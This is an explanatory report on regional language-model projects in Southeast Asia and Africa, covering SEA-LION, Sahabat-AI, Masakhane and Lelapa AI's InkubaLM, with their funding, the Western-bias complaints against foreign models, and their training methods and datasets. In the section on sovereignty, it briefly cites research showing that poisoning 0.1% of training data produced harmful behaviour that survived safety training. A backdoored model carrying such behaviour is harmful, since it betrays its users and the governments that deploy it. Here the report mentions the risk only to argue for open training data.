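# Southeast Asian and African language-model projects and the charge of Western bias

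## The projects and what they object to in Western models

Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments in Southeast Asia and Africa have set up projects to build language models, or the data for them, in their own languages. They did so because they think models from American firms such as OpenAI, Google and Meta serve these languages badly and carry foreign assumptions. Four of these projects are SEA-LION in Singapore, Sahabat-AI in Indonesia, the pan-African research network Masakhane and the South African company Lelapa AI, which makes a small model called InkubaLM. They differ considerably in who funds them, what they produce and what they object to in Western models.

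A large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "house" might be one token and "unhelpful" two. Its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, has 70 billion parameters, while InkubaLM has 400 million (Shikwambane, 2024, *InkubaLM*). A low-resource language has little digitised text to train on, however many people speak it. Nearly 300 million people speak Bahasa Indonesia, the national language of Indonesia, yet it counts as low-resource (Gordon, 2026, *Indosat CEO Vikram Sinha is building an AI for Indonesia's local languages*). Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds or controls itself, to depend less on foreign suppliers. The Indonesian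 mobile operator Indosat, for instance, offers what GoTo (2024), its partner in Sahabat-AI, called a "sovereign AI cloud service", although the service runs on processors from the American company Nvidia.

### Who runs the projects and who pays

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is a state project. AI Singapore, a national programme of the country's National Research Foundation, develops it and released the first models in late 2023. A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023) announced S$70 million from the same foundation over two years for a wider National Multimodal LLM Programme, which A*STAR, the state research agency, runs with AI Singapore and the digital-development authority IMDA. SEA-LION is one of two national models under the programme, according to Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION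 Summit 2025*, so the often-quoted S$70 million is not for SEA-LION alone. Tan also said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model competing on global leaderboards. Businesses can use the models free of charge. AI Singapore has also released a set of tests and, by its own count in *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*, more than a trillion tokens of text in the region's languages.

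Indosat, Indonesia's second-largest mobile carrier, and GoTo, a ride-hailing and technology group, lead Sahabat-AI. They launched it on 14 November 2024 with support from AI Singapore among others, releasing models of 8 and 9 billion parameters for Bahasa Indonesia and other local languages. A 70-billion-parameter model and a public chat service followed in June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. The government backs the project without running it. Indonesia's vice-president gave an address at the launch, and the state still holds 9.6% of Indosat, which was once a state enterprise. Ooredoo of Qatar and CK Hutchison of Hong Kong hold 65.6%, which is slightly awkward for a project that emphasizes sovereignty so heavily. Sahabat-AI is also not yet a business, and Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, told Gordon that his own team did not know how to make a business case for it. Prayoga (2026),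 in *Komdigi Buka Peluang Investasi AI, GoTo dan Telkomsel Sudah Kembangkan Teknologi Ini*, reports that GoTo launched a 27-billion-parameter model in October 2026, and Yeo (2026), in *GoTo makes its Indonesian-language AI available to the public*, describes a free GoTo release that month for Bahasa Indonesia and four regional languages.

Masakhane is a research community that the engineer Jade Abbott started in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning summer school held in Kenya that year, according to Stellenbosch University. Its name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu. It counts more than a thousand participants from 30 African countries, who produce datasets, translation models, tests and papers. Its early funding came from Google, the Lacuna Fund and the German development agency GIZ, according to Ars Electronica's *Masakhane*. A newer arm, the Masakhane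 African Languages Hub, is gathering data in 50 languages. The Hub's funding partners include the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good programme, according to *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (2026) by Chenai Chair, who leads the Hub.

Abbott also co-founded Lelapa AI, which began in 2022 and must support itself through sales. Its main product, Vulavula ("to talk" in Xitsonga), turns multilingual call-centre conversations into text that a company's English-language systems can search. Mzekandaba (2026) reports in *Lelapa AI eyes faster, ambitious growth* that the company is targeting telecoms and financial firms. Lelapa's InkubaLM model, from 2024, covers Swahili, Yoruba, isiXhosa, Hausa and isiZulu. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab supplied the computing credits to train it, according to ITWeb.

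### Three complaints, often made in one breath

People at all four projects say, in some form, that Western models work poorly in their languages, that these models carry foreign culture or values, and that relying on them leaves a country or a people dependent. A*STAR touches on all three complaints in one paragraph of its release. Each complaint can be true without the others. A model could write faultless Thai and still give answers to moral questions that reflect Californian values. A government could be content with the model's Thai and its values and still worry that a foreign company can withdraw the service.

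The projects also differ in emphasis. SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI focus more on values and national capability, in language close to that of their governments. Masakhane and Lelapa AI focus more on people whom technology has left out and on who gets to own and build it.

### Poor service in local languages

Leslie Teo, who heads AI products at AI Singapore, raised this complaint with the news site Context, asking whether developers should "force every person in Southeast Asia to adapt to the machine" or make the technology usable for people who speak no English. Context reported that people who tried Llama 2 or the French company Mistral's models in Indonesian or Thai at the time usually got gibberish in English. Patrick Walujo, then GoTo's chief executive, presented Sahabat-AI as filling gaps in context and cultural reference that global models had left.

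Chair argues that weak performance in African languages is a safety problem. Clinics across Africa are starting to use these tools, and a system that gives reliable guidance in English but weaker or misleading answers in ChiShona, Hausa or isiZulu in effect applies unequal standards to patients. Pelonomi Moiloa, Lelapa AI's chief executive, argued in the Sunday Times article *AI start-up will help give Africa a digital identity and voice* (2024) that imported technology fails in places with a complex cultural and linguistic context. Two years later Moiloa qualified that view, telling Mzekandaba that models had improved in certain local languages for which developers have a lot of data. Technical progress could make this complaint obsolete more easily than the other two.

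The best-known figure behind the charge of Western bias is already out of date. Teo told the trade magazine Computer Weekly, for *Sea-Lion explained*, that Southeast Asian content made up 13% of the data for the first SEA-LION and 0.5% of the data for Llama 2, or "26 times more". The first SEA-LION was trained on one trillion tokens, so 13% is about 130 billion. The comparison still shows that Meta had given the region's languages almost no weight in Llama 2, and that AI Singapore had deliberately changed the mix.

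The 26-fold figure compares a language's share of each model's training data, but a model's skill also depends on other things, including its size and the quality of the text. Teo offered the figure only as one reason for confidence. It also doesn't compare amounts of text, since a small share of a very large corpus can be a lot of text. The ratio is large mainly because Llama 2's share was so small. SEA-LION's own corpus was still about 64% English, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Both models date from 2023. AI Singapore has since built versions of SEA-LION on top of other developers' models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, according to Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The figure therefore doesn't show how today's SEA-LION compares with today's Western models.

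A demonstration from the same period illustrates what users were complaining about. AI Singapore prompted several models in Thai to describe ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, in Bahasa Indonesia. SEA-LION got the facts right and replied in Indonesian. Llama 2 failed, though accounts differ a little on how. Computer Weekly describes a lengthy answer in English that failed to identify ASEAN, while Fulcrum's *The SEA-LION Can Roar* attributes the failure to the Thai prompt. A regional model from the Chinese company Alibaba, built on Llama 2, identified ASEAN but named Venezuela as a member and, by Fulcrum's account, replied in Thai.

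This is a single prompt, run by the developer of the model that did best, and Fulcrum labels the result illustrative only. Neither account reports an answer from GPT-4, then the stronger Western competitor. The errors are in language and fact, so they support the complaint about poor service but have no bearing on whose values a model carries.

### Foreign culture and values

One objection is that Western models are ignorant of other cultures. Masakhane describes a technological space that "does not understand our names, our cultures, our places, our history", and traces this to colonialism. Chair (2026), in *Linguistic Diversity*, reports that a generative AI tool offered Chair a name it presented as African. When asked which language the name came from, the tool could only reply that it sounded African; the name was a string of syllables from no language. The Hub's stated task is to address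 the "underrepresentation and misrepresentation of African languages in AI", and the invented name is a fair example of misrepresentation.

The other objection is to a slant in values, which the Southeast Asian projects state more bluntly. Teo told Context that Western models "have a very particular West Coast American bias", are "very woke" and do not represent the region. He added that AI Singapore was trying to restore some balance and did not regard its own perspective as the only one. Sinha told Gordon that "the LLM is not neutral" and that a model that is not in a country's own language will have bias. In an earlier interview with Juro Osawa, for The Information's *Indonesia's Sovereign AI Play*, Sinha had said the same of models from the United States or China, so the charge is not aimed only at the West. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore extends it to safety filters, telling Thian that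 some Southeast Asian values might differ from those in the tech giants' models. ITWeb quotes Moiloa as saying "No one should have to assimilate to a culture outside of their own", which could cover both ignorance and slant.

The people making these claims did not support them with measurements. One example comes from AI Singapore's demonstration, which included a question about Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for three decades until 1998. SEA-LION's answer said Suharto's style could be called authoritarian but also credited him with a vision to modernise the country, whereas GPT-4 stressed corruption and human rights. An article in Fulcrum judged SEA-LION's answer more balanced and suggested Indonesians would receive it well. Context reported a similar contrast as a cause for worry. In the same article, Aliya Bhatia, of the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology,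 saw a risk of government-backed models "instilling a revisionist view of history". I think the two readings diverge because anyone who objects to a foreign slant has to say which local view should replace it, and Indonesians do not all hold the same view of Suharto.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Indonesians make this case most insistently. The Sahabat-AI launch release uses the term "digital sovereignty" in both its title and its text, and Walujo tied the project to President Prabowo Subianto's aims for digital sovereignty, as TelecomDrive's *Indosat Ooredoo, GoTo Launch Sahabat-AI LLM in Indonesia* reports. Sinha's economic fear is that countries will become mere "consumption markets" for AI if they do not speed up work on their own models. Nezar Patria, the deputy minister of communication and digital affairs, made a geopolitical argument in July 2026. He said that mastery of AI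 "will become a choke point for major countries to maintain their dominance", meaning a point in the supply chain where a few powers can put pressure on everyone else. Patria was speaking for the government, not for Sahabat-AI, and the remedy he described extends far beyond language models to electricity, water, chips, platforms and applications, as Antara News' *Indonesia seeks AI sovereignty through local models, digital talent* (2026) reports.

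Singapore makes a milder version of the charge. A*STAR asserted a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities in LLMs" in its release, but Teo told Context that AI Singapore wanted to complement the big models rather than compete with them.

People in the African projects worry more about communities depending on companies than about one state depending on another. Masakhane's values include data sovereignty, which means that Africans should decide what data represents them, keep ultimate ownership of it and know how others use it. Chair is suspicious of the sudden commercial interest in African languages and advises people to "follow the money". Companies may profit from language data while the speakers who supplied it build nothing, and states may use the same data for surveillance. Moiloa argues that Africans should build the technology they use, partly so that it works and partly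 to add to economic development.

All four projects still depend on American companies in some way. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION on Amazon's cloud with Nvidia processors, and Sahabat-AI's developers used Nvidia's hardware and software. Indosat also offers Google's Gemini to its own customers. Google and Microsoft help fund Masakhane's Hub, and Microsoft's credits paid for InkubaLM's computing. Owning a model removes one kind of dependence but can leave others. Indonesia's government does not appear to see a contradiction. Prayoga reports that in December 2026 its communications ministry was seeking global investment in AI as part of the effort to protect digital sovereignty.

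In the statements quoted above, Teo, Sinha, Walujo, Chair and Moiloa do not accuse Western firms of deliberate manipulation or use the phrase "cognitive security", which means roughly the ability of a country's people to form their beliefs without foreign manipulation. Saying that Western models endanger it would be a stronger charge, which someone at one of the projects may have made elsewhere. Sinha's phrase "cultural sovereignty" comes fairly close, as does Masakhane's wish to remedy "the effects of Euro-centricism on our beliefs". But Masakhane's remedy is to put African narratives at the centre of its work, and it does not present the matter as one of national security.

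## How SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI are built on foreign models

AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch. For each later version, it has taken another developer's model, called the base model, and trained it further on text from the region. The base model has to be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, but its training data need not be public.

SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI build on foreign models mainly because of cost. A company like Google or Meta has already paid to train the base model on trillions of tokens, and much of what the model learned about reasoning, code and general facts carries over to new languages. *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) calls starting from an existing model the most efficient way to build a regional one, and cites earlier work in which this also gave better results than training from scratch.

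| SEA-LION version | Released | Base models (parameters) | Developer of the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Late 2023 | None | None |
| v2.1 | 2024 | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Meta |
| v3 | 2024 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion) | Meta, Google |
| v4 | From late 2025 | Gemma 3 (27 billion), Qwen 3 (32 billion) | Google, Alibaba |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (30 and 120 billion) | Nvidia |

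In July 2026, *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) presented the switch from Llama to Qwen as part of a contest between American and Chinese companies in Singapore. Two months later, AI Singapore released a version that returned to an American base model.

### The recipe in SEA-LION v3

In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe how AI Singapore made version 3. They chose Gemma 2 as a base because it scored highest among the candidates on tests in several languages, and Llama 3.1 to show that the same procedure works on a weaker model.

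The team then did continued pre-training, which is further training of the base model on new text. After small trials with different mixes, it settled on 200 billion tokens, of which 55% were in Southeast Asian languages (which the team counts as including Chinese and Tamil), 25% were in English and 20% were computer code. Much of the regional text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered by language. The training took six days for the Llama version and ten for the Gemma version, on eight servers rented from Amazon.

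A quarter of the text was English, although the project's developers criticize other models for using too much of it. The English was included to limit catastrophic forgetting. Training on new text changes the same parameters that hold what the model already knows, so a model trained further on only Thai and Tamil would lose its English, and probably some of the reasoning it learned through English. Mixing in familiar text, known as replay, reduces this loss. Nguyen and colleagues write that even 5% replay helps significantly, and they follow an earlier recommendation of 25%. Ng and colleagues credit the English share with keeping version 3 competitive with its base models on English tests. Some forgetting still occurred, as the Llama version became worse at following instructions.

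Post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in a preferred way, had to restore that ability. The team used 16.8 million pairs of requests and suitable answers. The first 9.5 million were mostly in English and covered mathematics, code and reasoning. Of the remaining 7.3 million, about 5 million were in Southeast Asian languages and were generated by larger Gemma and Qwen models. AI Singapore also collected handwritten examples from native speakers, but these figures suggest they made up only a small share. Version 3 therefore learned how to answer Indonesian and Thai users mostly from examples produced by American and Chinese models. A further round of training used pairs of better and worse answers to steer the model towards the better ones.

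Merging combines the parameters of several related models into one. In the simplest form, a parameter that is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another becomes 0.3 in the merged model. AI Singapore used more elaborate formulas to recover abilities that the earlier training had damaged. It merged the Llama version with Meta's original Llama 3.1, SEA-LION v2.1 and a model from the American company Arcee AI, then merged in Meta's original again after the preference training. The final merged model scored 62 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's test suite for the region's languages, higher than Meta's model (41) and the two SEA-LION models that went into the merge (58 and 51).

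### From Gemma to Nemotron

AI Singapore trained the Gemma 3 version of SEA-LION v4 on Google's cloud with help from Google's engineers, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*. The team's experiments suggested that Gemma 3 had already been trained on most of the good public text in widely used languages such as Indonesian, so AI Singapore got better results from text that was probably new to the model. Nguyen and colleagues put the further training at about 500 billion tokens for the Gemma version and 100 billion for the Qwen version.

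Version 4.8 relies on Nvidia at almost every stage. It is built on two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, with 30 and 120 billion parameters. Both are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token (3 billion and 12 billion respectively), so they need less computation than their size suggests. AI Singapore trained the smaller one on 150 billion further tokens and the larger one on 33.5 billion. The training relied less than before on ordinary web text and more on questions with answers, worked reasoning, code, and sentences paired with their translations. Each pair matched English with another language, usually a Southeast Asian one, and the training covered both directions of translation.

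The text used for further pre-training contained no Filipino, the national language of the Philippines, so this stage could improve the model's Filipino only indirectly, through what it learned from other languages. AI Singapore did include Filipino in the instruction examples for post-training.

The main method of post-training was distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Developers usually collect the stronger model's answers and train the weaker model on them, much as AI Singapore had done with the Gemma and Qwen pairs. For version 4.8, the weaker model, or student, first generated its own answer. A teacher model, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, then assigned probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that answer. Training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the corrections applied to mistakes the student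 had made itself.

This training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. If there are only two possible tokens, and the student gives them 80% and 20% while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%, the sum is about 0.83. It falls to zero when the two agree. The penalty is heaviest when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one.

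During distillation, AI Singapore also trained the models on ordinary instruction examples. This stage took 12 hours for the smaller model and 24 for the larger. AI Singapore then merged each model with a finished Nemotron model of the same size.

Teo objected to a West Coast slant, and Nvidia is a Californian company. If its models have such a slant, distillation could plausibly pass it on, because it trains the student model to favour the same responses as the teacher. But many prompts have nothing to do with values, and the regional text and instruction examples may counteract the slant. The recipe alone can't settle whether using Nvidia's models undermines the complaint about foreign values, but it does show that training a model in Singapore doesn't guarantee Singaporean values.

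### The tokenizer problem

A base model comes with a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build one by finding the most frequent character sequences in a sample of text and giving each its own token. If the sample is mostly English, common English words get a single token, while the tokenizer splits words in a rarer script into many pieces. Computers store each Tamil, Khmer or Lao character as three bytes, and in the worst case a tokenizer uses one token for every byte.

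Nguyen and colleagues counted tokens to show this effect in OLMo 2, a model trained mainly on English, using a large collection of sentences paired with English translations. Their totals work out to an average of about 87 tokens for a Tamil sentence and 16 for its English translation. The gap was much smaller for Indonesian, which uses the Latin alphabet and averaged about 31 tokens, compared with 27 for the English.

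The Nemotron tokenizer has the same weakness. It splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's earlier tokenizer did. If a page of Tamil went from 500 tokens to 2,500, reading a thousand such pages at one dollar per million tokens would cost $2.50 instead of 50 cents. Writing a page would take 2,500 steps instead of 500, because the model produces one token at a time.

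A model can also handle only a fixed number of tokens at once, called its context window. AI Singapore post-trained version 4.8 with a window of 128,000 tokens, which holds 51 of these pages under the new tokenizer and would have held 256 under the old one. A Tamil speaker who wants a summary of a 100-page report would now have to split it, which the old tokenizer would not have required.

Training suffers too, because a billion tokens of Tamil now contain only as much text as 200 million did before. AI Singapore thinks this is one reason version 4.8 remains weaker in Tamil and Burmese than in Indonesian or Vietnamese. More data can still help a great deal. The larger model's Tamil score on SEA-HELM rose from 22 to 56 despite the tokenizer.

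Google DeepMind says developers can fix a weak tokenizer by adding tokens to the existing vocabulary or by training a new tokenizer. Training a new one requires a complete pre-training run, which loses much of the saving from starting with an existing model. AI Singapore had judged Gemma 3's tokenizer good enough to keep. It also kept Nemotron's, despite the known weakness, because changing it would have meant altering the parameters that connect tokens to the rest of the model, work it has left for later.

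### Sahabat-AI's versions

Sahabat-AI's 9-billion-parameter model of November 2024 is built on the Gemma version of SEA-LION v3, which AI Singapore made by further pre-training Google's model for the region. The Indonesian project then trained that version on about 50 billion more tokens, according to GoTo's *Gemma2 9B CPT Sahabat-AI v1*. GoTo and AI Singapore together developed the 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3, also with about 50 billion more tokens (model card, *llama3-8b-cpt-sahabatai-v1-base*). The Indian company Tech Mahindra also supported the project, according to Reuters' *Indonesia's Indosat, GoTo launch local-language AI model* (2024).

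NVIDIA's *gotocompany / gemma-2-9b-cpt-sahabatai-instruct* lists the post-training data for the 9-billion-parameter model as about 448,000 instruction pairs in Indonesian, 96,000 in Javanese, 98,000 in Sundanese and 129,000 in English. This is far less than SEA-LION's 16.8 million pairs, but a quarter of it is in Javanese and Sundanese, which version 3 of SEA-LION did not officially support. Support for such languages is probably the most a national project adds to a regional one.

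GoTo and AI Singapore also developed the 70-billion-parameter model of June 2025. It uses Meta's Llama 3.1 tokenizer and carries Meta's licence, according to GoTo's *Llama-Sahabat-AI-v2-70B-IT*. That licence requires the model's name to begin with "Llama". The model added Balinese and Batak. GoTo and Indosat worked with Indonesian universities and with media groups such as Kompas and Tempo to adapt it to local use. It can run on two Nvidia H100 processors, according to DealStreetAsia's *Indonesia’s GoTo, Indosat launch updated version of AI model Sahabat-AI*.

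The Jakarta Post's *GoTo unveils open-source local language AI model at Bali Tech Week* (2026) presents the 27-billion-parameter model of October 2026 as GoTo's, but its base is unclear. It may be Gemma 3, which comes in the same size and which AI Singapore used to build a version of SEA-LION v4. The matching size is weak evidence, though, because a developer could build a 27-billion-parameter model without starting from Gemma 3.

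It also seems to lack the Sahabat-AI name. By May 2026 GoTo was presenting the three older models as "GoTo-AI" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while Sinha was still describing Sahabat-AI as central to Indosat's plans. The two partners may be diverging, at least in how they market the models.

### How sovereign are these models?

GoTo's *Sahabat-AI Gets Smarter* (2025) describes the 70-billion-parameter model as "designed from the ground up" to serve Indonesia's digital sovereignty. That description is exaggerated, since the model starts from Meta's Llama. The release also makes a more specific and defensible claim, that the data and processors that serve the model are in Indonesia or on users' own servers. A ministry or a bank can therefore use it without sending its documents to an American company.

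The objection is that nearly everything else is foreign. Both projects' base models come from American and Chinese companies, Nvidia supplies the chips and SEA-LION's teacher model, and foreign companies own most of Indosat. Nguyen and colleagues add that developers of open-weight base models generally don't disclose their training data, so a regional developer can't check it. They cite research in which tampering with as little as 0.1% of the training data produced harmful behaviour that survived later safety training. Being unable to check the data seriously weakens any claim to control a model meant for government use.

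When Sinha presented Indosat's results for the first quarter of 2026, he told analysts that a partnership to offer Google's Gemini could raise revenue per customer. Sahabat-AI still lacked a business case, but Sinha was confident that one would emerge. He told Gordon that Indosat had not been promoting the service to build up daily or monthly users. Downloads of the first two Sahabat-AI models had passed 35,000 by June 2025, which shows some interest among developers but brings in no money by itself.

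There are signs of how these models might support a business, but a company can save money with a model, or rent out the machines that run it, even if the model isn't Indonesian. GoTo uses Sahabat-AI to interpret searches in its food-delivery service, and DealStreetAsia reports that more searches now end in an order. *Perkuat Kedaulatan Ekosistem AI Nasional, Lintasarta Hadirkan Deka LLM* (Suheriadi, 2026) reported in November that Lintasarta, a company in the Indosat group, had begun offering businesses access to AI models and infrastructure under the name Deka LLM.

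Defenders of this approach can reply that adaptation is cheap. The further pre-training of the 30-billion SEA-LION v4.8 took 114 hours on 32 Nvidia processors, or about 3,650 processor-hours. Nguyen and colleagues trained a regional model, OpenSEAL, for 180 hours on eight processors of the same type, and put the cost at under US$12,000 at commercial rates. At the same rate, the SEA-LION run would cost roughly US$30,000. That excludes salaries, data, failed experiments and post-training, but a small country can afford to repeat the process whenever a better base model appears.

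A second advantage is that nobody can withdraw weights that a developer has already downloaded. OpenAI could cut off a country's access to its service, but SEA-LION v4.8 would keep working even if Nvidia stopped publishing models. Developers can also switch to a different base model. Ng and colleagues applied the same recipe to both Llama and Gemma, and AI Singapore has since moved to Qwen and Nemotron. OpenSEAL may also offer a way around the secrecy of training data, since it is built on OLMo 2, which is also American but has public training data.

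Switching base models protects a country well against being cut off by one supplier, but less well against dependence on foreign suppliers as a group. A new base can have a worse tokenizer for some languages, as Nemotron did for Tamil. If foreign companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models, SEA-LION and Sahabat-AI would keep their existing models but gradually fall behind. Chips are a more immediate weakness, because both projects need them to train new versions and to serve users. Prayoga reported in December 2026 that Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, was preparing a response to new American limits on exports of AI chips and servers.

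## How Masakhane and Lelapa AI build data and small models

African developers began with data rather than large models mainly because they have had far less text than AI Singapore, which could train a foreign model further on 200 billion tokens. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but only 0.057% of the pages in Common Crawl, the web archive that AI Singapore also used, are in any of them, according to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026). The group, a laboratory at the University of Pretoria, pooled the best open collections it could find into 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages. About half of that is Afrikaans and Swahili, while 86 languages have fewer than ten thousand tokens each, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

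Some of the missing text was already online. Developers select pages by automatic language labels, so a Hausa page mislabelled as Arabic never reaches a Hausa model. Other pages had never been in Common Crawl's web archive. At the Pretoria group's request, 85 contributors in 19 countries compiled 700 web addresses covering 34 languages. The group credits this campaign with adding 343,000 African-language pages to Common Crawl's late-2025 collection, in which the number of Setswana pages nearly quadrupled.

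### How speakers take part

Researchers in this field call work "extractive" when it treats a language as raw material. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which outsiders ask speakers for a lot of labour but give them little pay or credit and no say over the resulting models. Marivate, a professor at the University of Pretoria and co-founder of Lelapa AI, argues that this also produces bad science, because researchers without speakers on their teams relied on automatic scores from noisy test data and saw progress that wasn't there.

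Masakhane's remedy is to involve native speakers at every stage. In one such project, Onyothi Nekoto, a Masakhane member, and colleagues produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team couldn't release the data because they found no licence that would benefit the people who had made it.

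Rajab and colleagues did release a dataset, though of recorded speech rather than newly written text. Lelapa AI made it with the transcription company Way With Words, and two contributors, Nekoto and Jade Abbott, also belong to Masakhane. The team chose isiXhosa because it has millions of speakers but only about 61 hours of public recordings. For a script, they took articles from *Vuk'uzenzele*, a South African government magazine, cut them by hand into passages of 90 to 120 words and removed errors such as stray page numbers.

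The team then recruited eight native speakers, four women and four men. Each sent in a sample recording and got individual feedback on noise, fluency and pace. Some switched to English whenever they reached a number, so the team asked them to read numbers in isiXhosa. The team collected ten hours of speech with transcripts. The speakers received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate.

To check the recordings, the team fine-tuned a speech-recognition model from Meta on them. The share of words it got wrong fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test covered only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so it shows little more than that the data are usable. The speakers' participation was also fairly limited. By this account, they mostly read aloud, while researchers and companies chose the text and wrote the licence. Marivate concedes that meaningful participation is hard to sustain at scale, and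 would rather see one carefully checked dataset that meets a local need than millions of unchecked tokens.

### The LINGUA Africa grants

The Masakhane African Languages Hub now pays other groups to do this kind of work. In May 2026, the Hub and its funders, Microsoft, Google.org and the Gates Foundation, opened a call for proposals named LINGUA Africa. HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026) listed grants of $50,000 to $250,000, plus up to $400,000 in credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. The Hub received more than 800 applications, according to its *Announcement successful applicants*, and in August it announced 26 awards, a success rate of about 3%. It offered some support only as computing credits. Brittle Paper, a site on African literature, reported that 85% of the applications came from Africa.

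The winners cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. Arusha Technical College is recording Tanzanian Sign Language, and the Nigerian group HausaNLP is adapting speech tools to four dialects of Hausa. Many of the other projects collect speech, often for use in clinics or on farms. Five of the 26 organisations are based outside Africa, with three in the United States, one in France and one in the United Arab Emirates.

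### InkubaLM

InkubaLM predates these grants. Unlike the current SEA-LION models, it is not built on a foreign base model. The Lelapa AI team and its academic partners (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) trained its 0.4 billion parameters from scratch on 2.4 billion tokens. About 1.9 billion of these are in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiZulu and isiXhosa, with Swahili supplying about 1.2 billion and isiXhosa only 62.5 million. The rest are in English and French, which many Africans mix into their own languages.

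Training InkubaLM from scratch let the team build its own tokenizer and know exactly what text went in, but the model inherited nothing from a larger one. Training took 16 days on eight Nvidia processors, or about 3,100 processor-hours. AI Singapore used only slightly more processor-hours to further pre-train the smaller SEA-LION v4.8, although the processors probably differed in speed.

Lelapa AI released two datasets with the model. One, Inkuba-Mono, is the training text, gathered from open collections on sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. Its quality may be uneven. When Lombard, Mawere and colleagues (2026) reused it for South African languages in *MzansiText and MzansiLM*, they kept only 27% of its words after filtering, compared with 96% for another web collection. Some of the discarded text may have been in languages they weren't targeting.

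Inkuba-Instruct is a post-training dataset with 148 million training examples. The team built it by turning existing labelled datasets, several of them from Masakhane, into instructions with answers. They wrote the instructions in English and translated them by hand into the five African languages. The dataset covers six tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering, but more than 99.9% of the source material is translation data.

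In 2024, Tonja and colleagues compared InkubaLM with six open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their results, averaged across languages.

| Task | InkubaLM | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Best model | InkubaLM's place among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 30.9 | 27.2 | MobiLlama, 34.9 | 2nd |
| Translating from English | 8.2 | 3.8 | LOLA, 9.8 | 2nd |
| Translating into English | 6.8 | 17.1 | Llama 3, 17.1 | 4th |
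| Knowledge questions (AfriMMLU) | 26.2 | 28.1 | Gemma, 30.3 | 3rd |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (AfriXNLI) | 33.5 | 37.7 | BLOOMZ, 41.5 | 6th |

InkubaLM's two second places each depend on a single language. It had the best sentiment score in Swahili (42.5) but the worst of the seven models in Hausa (22.3). The translation scores use BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. InkubaLM scored 21 when translating into isiZulu and no more than 7 into any other language. The translation figures may be unreliable, because two rival models have identical scores in four of the five languages, which looks like a copying error.

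On the last two tasks, InkubaLM did about as well as guessing, which would score roughly 25 on questions with four options and 33 on those with three. The team's own figures show Llama 3 beating InkubaLM on AfriXNLI, although Shikwambane, writing for Lelapa AI, stated the opposite. InkubaLM did surprisingly well for its size against much larger models, but partly because those models were so poor in these languages. The comparison also left out GPT-4, and all the models in it are now old.

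### Smaller models, and newer ones

In 2025 Lelapa AI and the data-science platform Zindi ran a contest to shrink InkubaLM so that it could run on cheap phones or without a steady connection. More than 490 people entered and cut the model's size by up to 75%, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa's First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*. The winner, Yvan Carré of Cameroon, combined distillation with quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer digits.

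Stefan Strydom of South Africa came second with a version that he cut to 40 million parameters, partly by trimming the vocabulary. InkubaLM's tokenizer has 61,788 tokens, and the model stores a table of 2,048 numbers for each, or about 127 million parameters in total. Models often keep one such table for input and another for output, and two would take up 60% of InkubaLM. Strydom used a single table for both. His version is about 90% smaller than the original, so it's unclear why Lelapa AI gives 75% as the maximum reduction. The company says performance held up but published no scores with the announcement.

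Lelapa AI planned to build several of the entries into future versions of InkubaLM, which it described as a base model and not a finished product. It had announced no successor on its blog by the end of April 2026. The company has since talked more about speech. In September 2026 Moiloa told Mzekandaba that the company had built speech generation for three languages, wanted to extend it to all the languages it offers, and hoped to expand beyond Africa.

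Lombard and colleagues at the University of Cape Town built MzansiLM, a newer small model with 125 million parameters that covers all eleven of South Africa's official written languages. But 84% of its training text is in Afrikaans or English, and isiNdebele has only about 0.8 million tokens. When the team capped Afrikaans and English at a quarter each, the model got worse.

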